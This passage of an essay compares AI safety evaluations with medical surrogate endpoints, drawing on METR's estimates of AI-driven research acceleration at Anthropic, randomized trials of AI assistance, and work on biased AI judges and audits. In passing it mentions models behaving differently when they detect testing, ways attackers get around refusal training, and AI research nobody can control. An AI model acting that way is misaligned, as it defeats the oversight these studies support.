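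Step 4 requires good ideas and enough computing power to test them, as well as speed. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. That suggests models still have poor judgement about what is worth doing, at least in this field.

Cotra estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must become for overall AI progress to double in speed. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better methods. If each normally accounts for half of the improvement, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so labour has to become about nine times as productive, because nine is the square of three. New methods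 also get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is a tenfold speed-up in labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

The same formula can estimate the change in overall progress from METR's pilot result. If researchers worked 1.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, they would find better methods about 1.34 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 1.17 times as fast. This rough illustration shows how a large improvement early in the chain can become a small one later.

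Step 5 appears to have happened already, at least at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

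METR's published measure of progress is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Treating it as an observed outcome therefore means testing one indicator against another, as researchers did when they used images of artery walls to judge torcetrapib. This comparison can be useful, but it doesn't measure what happens to people.

The acceleration also surprised some experts who follow these indicators closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

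Nobody has observed step 6. It could also fail for a reason the chain leaves out, since faster research might produce better safety methods sooner, reducing the risk. The reasoning behind encainide also failed at the last step because it left something out. Omissions from the argument about AI could make the danger either smaller or larger than it appears.

### The Prentice criteria for an AI system

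Kaur compares AI safety tests with surrogate endpoints and argues that a proxy supports claims about the true outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same comparison for the tests companies run before changing an AI product. Neither works through Prentice's conditions for a harm that has never occurred, so the translation below extends their comparison and is not an established method.

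| In a clinical trial | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Treatment, compared with placebo | A change to a model or its safeguards, compared with leaving it alone |
| Surrogate | The indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model answers |
| True outcome | The harm, such as an attack that kills many people |
| Bypass pathway | A way for the change to affect the harm without affecting the indicator |
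| Capture condition | At any given score, the risk of harm is the same with and without the change |
| Prognostic condition | The risk of harm differs between systems with different scores |

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about toxins, and the share it answers in a test falls from 40 to 10 percent. The capture condition requires the retrained model to be exactly as dangerous as a model that answered 10 percent without the training. The condition would fail if, for example, the model had only learned to refuse questions worded like those in the test.

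Checking either condition requires data on the harm. If a harm has never occurred, its observed rate is zero at every score, with and without the change. The capture condition then seems to hold, because the change doesn't affect the observed rate, and the prognostic condition seems to fail, because that rate doesn't vary with the score. Neither result is evidence for or against the indicator.

A record without catastrophes limits the risk only loosely. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ *n*. If a hundred models had each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe, that upper end would be about 3 percent per model per year. The limit would apply only to models like those hundred, and developers are mainly worried about more capable models.

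Schultzberg points out that even if the harm were common, an AI product's test score and the outcome could not be measured on the same unit. In a drug trial, each patient has both a surrogate value and an outcome. A test of an AI product scores the model's answers, while the outcome is something users do. Schultzberg concludes that Prentice's condition "cannot be naturally assessed" in this setting.

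Trial-level surrogacy means that a change's effect on the test score predicts its effect on the outcome. Each change to the system counts as one trial, so the score and the outcome don't have to be measured on the same units. Schultzberg proves that either kind of surrogacy can hold without the other. Companies can study the trial-level relationship for outcomes such as sales or resolved complaints because they have run many experiments on users, but they have no such record for catastrophes.

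The conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox are no easier to meet. One of the three requires the change to improve scores across their whole range, not just on average. A developer can check this with test results alone. The other two compare outcomes, so nobody can check them for a harm that has never occurred.

### Checks that remain possible

Developers can still list the bypass pathways they can think of. In the toxin example, an attacker might get around the training by rewording a question, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, stealing a copy of the model and removing its safeguards, or using another company's model. The developer's own reaction can also be a pathway. Suppose attackers send the original model 1,000 questions a year and it answers 400 of them. Reassured by the retrained model's better test score, the company offers it to ten times as many people, and it receives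 10,000 such questions and answers 1,000. The test score is accurate and has fallen by three quarters, from 40% to 10%, but attackers get two and a half times as many answers.

A list like this is useful because the developer may be able to block some of the pathways, but it doesn't show whether any are missing. Pharmacologists writing one for flecainide in 1986 would have included proarrhythmia but probably called it rare in the patients who later joined CAST.

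Researchers can also test the intermediate steps of the argument. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides a benchmark's assumptions into two groups. Task assumptions concern whether the test resembles real use, and researchers can check them by comparing conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do with the answers, and no benchmark can check them. In a medical example, Raman and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between test scores and real performance to each group.

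They recommend staged evaluation, which starts with a benchmark and then tests the assumptions one after another. For a biological weapon, researchers could test whether volunteers with access to a model do better at a harmless laboratory task than volunteers without it, and whether they follow the model's advice correctly. Such experiments might well show that the argument fails at an early step, which would be reassuring. If each assumption held, the researchers would still have to stop before testing the last one.

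Finally, developers can limit their claims to one class of change. LDL cholesterol is a good surrogate for drugs that work through the LDL receptor and a doubtful one for other drugs. An AI test may likewise be reliable for only one kind of safeguard. Schultzberg shows how pooling different classes of change can mislead. In an artificial example with two classes, test effects do not predict outcomes within either class, but the R-squared is 0.81 when the classes are pooled. This could happen with AI if small changes to a model's instructions barely affected either the test or the outcome, while switching to a better model improved both. A company looking at the pooled data would think the test was excellent, even though the test could not help it choose between two sets of instructions.

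### Forecasts, precautions and targets

The medical failures matter more for some uses of an AI indicator than for others. This is an inference from the drug trials, and no experiment on AI has tested it.

An analyst may use the time horizon to forecast when models will be able to do a month of work on their own. The time horizon only has to be a good prognostic marker for this purpose. HDL cholesterol is still one, and a doctor can reasonably keep using it to estimate a patient's risk. A forecast from the time horizon may be wrong because the trend changes or because test tasks differ from real work, but the deaths in CAST are no reason to distrust it.

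A company or government may instead use an indicator to trigger precautions, such as tighter security or a delay before release. Similarly, a cardiologist who sees many extra heartbeats on a recording may decide to watch the patient more closely. This can be sensible even if the extra beats are harmless in themselves, as long as patients who have them are in more danger. However, even if an indicator correctly signals danger, it takes separate evidence to show that a precaution such as tighter security reduces the risk.

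The medical failures bear most directly on the third use of AI indicators, which is as targets. A developer changes a model or adds a safeguard, sees the score for dangerous behaviour fall, and concludes that the risk has fallen too. Doctors reasoned the same way about extra heartbeats, HDL cholesterol and lipoprotein(a). In each case the drug moved the measure as intended, but doctors were wrong to assume that the patient had become safer by a corresponding amount.

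A change to a model can also distort the measurement. Companies often use one AI model to judge another's answers. In an example from Schultzberg, the judge is 3 percentage points less likely to recognize a good answer when it comes from the new version of a product. The new version gives good answers 2 points more often, but its measured score falls by a quarter of a point. Running more tests makes the measured score more precise but doesn't correct the error. A similar error could make a model look safer if the judge failed to recognize harmful answers written in the new version's style.

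Choosing the best of many changes makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tries a hundred changes and keeps the one that lowers the score most. Each change has a real effect on risk and a separate effect that shows up only in the test. If the two effects are independent and follow equally wide bell curves centred on zero, on average only half of the chosen change's improvement in score is real. The more the test-only effects vary, the smaller the real share. Drug companies selected similarly when they looked for compounds that raised HDL cholesterol as much as possible.

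An indicator that triggers precautions can turn into a target. If crossing a threshold requires a developer to take expensive measures, the developer has a reason to prefer results below it. There are often several defensible ways to calculate the figure, so the developer can choose one that gives a lower result without being dishonest.

Anthropic's reports on automated research show how much room for interpretation there can be. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because it cited a staff survey that was weak evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher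 true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its wording to avoid the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had now met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

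### How well the comparison with medicine holds

The lesson from failed surrogate endpoints can apply to an AI indicator when a developer changes a model to improve its score, because that change is an intervention, as a drug is. There is good reason not to apply the lesson to forecasts, which only require measuring the model. Encainide killed some patients who took it, but recording their heartbeats would not have harmed them. Similarly, measuring a model's time horizon doesn't make the model more dangerous.

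Acting on a false alarm may also cost little. Suppose a delay costs a company $100 million and the possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than one in 10,000, so even a fairly unreliable indicator could justify it. Other precautions could be more harmful. Patients could die if a company holds back a model that helps doctors, and if only the most careful companies pause, less careful ones may take the lead. The probabilities in such a calculation are also little more than judgements, because there are no outcomes to learn from.

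If a model really can't help with any stage of making a weapon, nobody can get that help from it. Heart recordings offered no such assurance, because a patient without extra beats could still die suddenly. A low score on a test for this ability is therefore quite reassuring when the model lacks the ability. It is less reassuring when the model has the ability but a safeguard hides it, because someone may find a way past the safeguard. Testers also have to be sure they have drawn out everything the model can do, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

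An indicator can also make an unsafe system look safe, and people release systems on that basis. Kaur calculates how little a clean result shows when harm is rare. Suppose we think a model gives a harmful answer to either 1 request in 100 or 1 in 200, and consider both rates equally likely. If it gives none in 520 tests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 percent. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability only to 44 percent. For 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it stays at almost exactly 50 percent, and a developer would need about 139,000 clean tests to halve the odds of the higher rate.

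More skilful testing can help. Kaur gives the example of a method that would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. But to know those percentages, testers must have tried the method on models they already knew to be dangerous or safe, and for the gravest harms they can only guess which models those are.

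AI also changes much faster than biology. Human hearts work the same way as they did in 1989, so the results of CAST still apply. Developers release new models every few months, often with new training methods, and people keep finding new uses for them. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues draw lessons from the regulation of drugs, cars and aircraft. They note that developers often design generative AI systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to define what a test should measure. Even if researchers validated an indicator on one generation of models, they would have to argue from mechanism that it still worked on the next.

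Relying on an indicator can also hide its failure. Schultzberg explains that once a company approves changes on test results alone, it no longer measures their real effects. If the test stops predicting those effects, the company's remaining experiments may look the same as before. Schultzberg proposes running full experiments on a random sample of the approved changes.

That remedy works for harms that are frequent and small enough to study. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend monitoring after release, modeled on the American database of side effects that helped to reveal heart inflammation in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination, and it has the same limit. Monitoring could show whether a safeguard reduces fraud or minor hacking. Success there would be only weak evidence that the safeguard reduces catastrophic attacks, because the people capable of them may be much better at getting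 around it than ordinary criminals.

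## AI indicators tested against outcomes, 2025 and 2026

Researchers cannot test an AI indicator against a catastrophe that has not happened, but they can test it against effects of AI that are common enough to measure. In 2025 and 2026 they measured how AI affected the time programmers took to do their work, whether novices could complete laboratory tasks, and whether members of the public could identify an illness. They could then compare the results with expectations based on test scores or expert opinion.

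### Programmers working with and without AI

By early 2025, AI models were scoring well on programming tests, and people had finished simple, artificial tasks faster with AI. In one experiment, programmers using AI built a very basic web server 56 percent faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial for METR that tested whether AI saved 16 experienced programmers time in their ordinary work.

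The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

The programmers had expected the opposite, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Machine-learning experts predicted a cut of 38 percent and economists 39 percent. Even after finishing the work, the programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

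The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks. Cardiologists made a similar mistake when they used extra heartbeats, which helped identify patients at higher risk of death, to judge whether drugs that suppressed those heartbeats would save lives.

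METR (2025) suspected that AI might not slow programmers down in general, but considered it a much more robust finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it gave the answers little weight because of this finding, the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

Becker and colleagues studied recordings of the programmers' screens to find the causes of the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which made it harder for AI to help. The result might have been different for a small new project.

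Programming benchmarks may also have overstated AI's ability. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed human review. A benchmark relying only on automatic checks would have counted much of that code as a success.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results of both trials, as reported in METR (2026).

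| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI now seemed to help, though both new intervals are consistent with no effect. The real benefit was probably larger than measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about how much faster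 AI had made programmers.

Test scores rose during 2025, and AI's effect on working time apparently improved too. The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's later pilot also fits this pattern. The scores were therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of change, but experienced programmers were not saving time in early 2025, despite the high scores.

By the end of 2025, an experiment of this kind was more likely to understate the benefit of AI than to exaggerate it. Random assignment still worked for the tasks people submitted, but those tasks no longer represented all their work. The same could happen in a drug trial if the patients who expected to benefit most refused to risk receiving a placebo.

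### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025 the best models scored higher than experts on several tests of biological knowledge, which raised the concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

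The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on laboratory tasks without instruction in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

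The main outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate precisely how much AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 2.25, the ratio that the forecasters' figures imply. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed, but they may have been right about the relative benefit of AI.

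Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach later steps. Complete success was so rare that they learned more from counting steps, a surrogate for finishing.

The trial found a smaller benefit than high scores on knowledge tests had suggested. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

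The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. The result is evidence that a knowledge test can overstate how much a model helps in practice, but it cannot be used as an upper limit on the help a novice could get today.

### Patients asking for medical advice

A randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, found a larger gap between test performance and outcomes. It used models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The models identified the medical condition 95 percent of the time when given a complete description of a patient. Members of the public who described the case to a model and then decided for themselves identified it only 34 percent of the time, no better than people without AI.

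Raman and colleagues traced where the 61 points went:

| What the researchers changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete question, and the model answers | 95% |
| Ordinary users write the question | 83% |
| Users and the model exchange several messages | 64% |
| Users decide for themselves | 34% |

The first two losses come from failed task assumptions and the last from failed outcome assumptions, which no benchmark can test. The first two losses might have been divided differently if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

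The same trial also tested decisions about what the patient should do next, such as stay at home or go to hospital. The models alone were right 56 percent of the time and people using them 44 percent, a gap of 12 points. The models scored much higher on identifying conditions, but those scores were a far worse guide to how well people using the models would do.

Raman and colleagues also describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who decide which patients to test for illnesses such as malaria. With AI, the workers reconsidered their decisions and rated the notes on their patients more highly. But they got no better at testing the patients who needed it, so their good opinion of the AI was a poor surrogate for its usefulness.

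### Code output and the pace of progress at Anthropic

Software companies can easily count how much code their engineers produce. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a public sale of shares, Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of this code comes from AI, with Claude's share at 90 percent according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

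METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The filing uses a different baseline, comparing the amount of code in one quarter with the amount in 2024. If progress was already speeding up during 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that acceleration, and a comparison with 2024 alone would give a figure above two. Code may also take months to affect the models that a company trains.

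Even with the same baseline, 45 times as much code would mean a smaller increase in progress. Under Cotra's simple formula, which accounts for research's need for computing power, making researchers 45 times as productive would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast. If overall progress doubled, the formula implies that researchers would be about nine times as productive, so code output would overstate the productivity gain about fivefold.

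Thomas Kwa of METR and others suggest one reason in a discussion of Anthropic's code output. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every finished result needs a fixed amount of both. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. For code to increase 45-fold, each result would have to use more than 22 times as much code as before. This could happen if engineers now write code to try out many ideas they would once have dropped. The assumption of fixed amounts is extreme, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

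The 2025 trial of programmers provides more direct evidence. With AI, they wrote 47 percent more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took 19 percent longer to finish. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because programmers sometimes did more than the task required. Still, a manager who counted only lines of code would have thought AI was making this group more productive.

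METR's figure is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on the benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

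According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Code output therefore exaggerated a change that was probably real. Experts who had expected little acceleration underestimated it.

### Two kinds of surrogacy for an AI test

Each of these studies examined only one or a few interventions. Researchers need many to learn whether larger improvements in an indicator bring larger improvements in an outcome. Software companies often have them. For example, a company may change the instructions for its AI customer-service agent every week, score each new version on a set of test questions, and then run an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users at random and compares their results with everyone else's.

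Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company like Spotify could skip the A/B test. Skipping it requires trial-level surrogacy. Individual-level surrogacy, as defined by the Prentice criteria, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Schultzberg constructs a case to prove that it is not sufficient. The case has four equally common kinds of change, and every user in it has both a score and an outcome.

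| Change | Effect on the score | Effect of each extra point of score on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Within each A/B test, the change affects the outcome only through the score, so the capture condition holds exactly. The score also predicts the outcome. But a company that sees a score rise by 1 point can't tell whether it made change A or change B, and a 2-point rise is no more informative. At each level, half of the changes help users and half harm them.

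Something like this could happen if longer answers scored better. They might help customers with a complicated bill but annoy those who only wanted a phone number. Answer length might explain the whole effect in each A/B test, but its direction would depend on which customers the change reached.

The second case has the opposite result. Suppose every change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, while among users of the same version the score does not predict the outcome. A change's effect on the score then perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But among users with the same score, those with the new version do better than those with the old one, so the capture condition fails, and a company that required it would reject a test that correctly predicts the effect of every change.

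### Noise in the records of past changes

A company can also misjudge a test because it never sees the true effects of its changes. The set of test questions is limited, and so is the number of users in each A/B test, so both effects are estimates. Schultzberg shows that this noise shrinks the apparent relationship between them:

observed R² = reliability of the score effects × reliability of the outcome effects × true R²

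Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated effects that comes from real differences between the effects of the changes. In an invented example, the real effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so the reliability of the estimates is 4/5, or 0.8. The real effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and error adds another 0.09, so the reliability of those estimates is 0.5. If the true R-squared is 0.6, the company will observe an R-squared of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it may discard a useful test.

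If the company knows the size of the errors, it can subtract their variance. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the estimate averaged about 0.13 without this correction and about 0.53 with it.

The correction can also make a test look too good. It assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may be false if the company calculates both from the same user sessions. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true R-squared of 0.6 was estimated at 0.98. Using records of only those changes that had already passed an earlier check can also mislead, and in one such example the corrected estimate was 1.

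Even with a true R-squared of 0.6, most decisions would require an A/B test. Schultzberg uses the surrogate threshold effect from medicine to calculate how much a score must rise for a change to have at most a 10 percent chance of failing to help users. In the example, this is 2.9 percentage points. Without an A/B test, the company could approve 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent, but it would have to test the other 80 percent.

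### How a biased judge reverses a result

Noise is not the only problem, because an AI judge can also be less accurate for one version than for another. In Schultzberg's example of such a judge, the old version of a product gives good answers 63 percent of the time and the new version 65 percent. The judge passes 90 percent of the old version's good answers, but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because it dislikes their style. It wrongly passes 5 percent of bad answers from either version. The measured pass rates are then:

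old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent

The new version appears to be a quarter of a point worse, when it is really 2 points better. If the judge had been equally accurate for both versions, the new one would have scored 1.7 points higher. That would understate the gain but still show an improvement, and a company could correct for the understatement.

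Suppose the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs between versions by at most 3 points. The measured fall of 0.25 points could then reflect anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2. To narrow this range, people have to check a sample of answers from both versions. Checking only the old version, or checking the judge once and assuming its accuracy stays the same, would not reveal the bias. One known source of such bias is that models tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

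### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, an American website that ran thousands of randomized experiments on its headlines between 2013 and 2015. Each experiment showed different visitors different headlines for the same article and counted how many clicked. The test used 183 headline changes, one from each experiment that remained after excluding those with faulty randomization or too few visitors.

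An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 2024, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The effects on these ratings had a reliability of 0.93 and the effects on clicks 0.74, so noise was not a serious problem. Even after correction for noise, the R-squared between the two sets of effects was only 0.023. The rule for approving changes would have required a headline's rating to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so all 183 changes would have needed an A/B test.

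This is weak evidence about AI tests in general, because a vague headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the story. Schultzberg chose a test that measured something other than the outcome to show that a test can be precise without being predictive. A judge that rated how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks better. There were only 9 to 27 examples of each kind of headline change, too few to establish whether the ratings worked for any one kind.

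### Random audits

Once a company approves high-scoring changes without an A/B test, it tests only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that the results of these tests are consistent with any share of the approved changes being harmful, from none to all.

Doctors who prescribed encainide in the 1980s were in a similar position. They could see that a patient's extra heartbeats had stopped, but they had no comparable group of untreated patients with which to compare deaths.

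Schultzberg proposes auditing a random sample of the approved changes with A/B tests. The sample has to be random because a team that picks its own cases might choose the changes it doubts or those it is proudest of, and neither group represents the rest. The company doesn't have to delay these changes, because it can release them to most users while a small group keeps the old version for comparison.

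A simulation of a company shows what the audits can detect. The company considers 150 changes per period and accepts a 10 percent risk that an approved change does not help users. From the seventh period on, changes that raise the score by more than 2 points no longer bring users any further benefit, as might happen if engineers learned to optimize for the test.

| | No audits | 40% of approved changes audited |
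|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the company detects the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Harmful changes approved after the problem begins, per run | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, 31 percent of the approved changes are harmful, about three times the promised rate, but the company's ordinary A/B tests look almost normal. With audits, the company typically notices the problem after three and a half periods and goes back to testing every change. The 40 percent audit rate is high, and a lower rate would take longer to reveal the problem. The simulation also assumes a sudden, lasting break, and a slow decline might be harder to detect.

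### Mild outcomes as surrogates for a catastrophe

For a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, an audit could count only milder events, such as cases of fraud, which would then be surrogates too.

All the outcomes in the studies above have this limitation. The time programmers save, for example, is several steps away from AI research that nobody can control. If an indicator predicts the milder outcome, that supports one step in the argument about the catastrophe but doesn't test the later steps.

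The laboratory trial could overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would not have that help, so success in the trial would not have shown that a novice could carry out an attack. But the participants were beginners who worked four hours a day for eight weeks. An attacker might have scientific training, several years and a better model.
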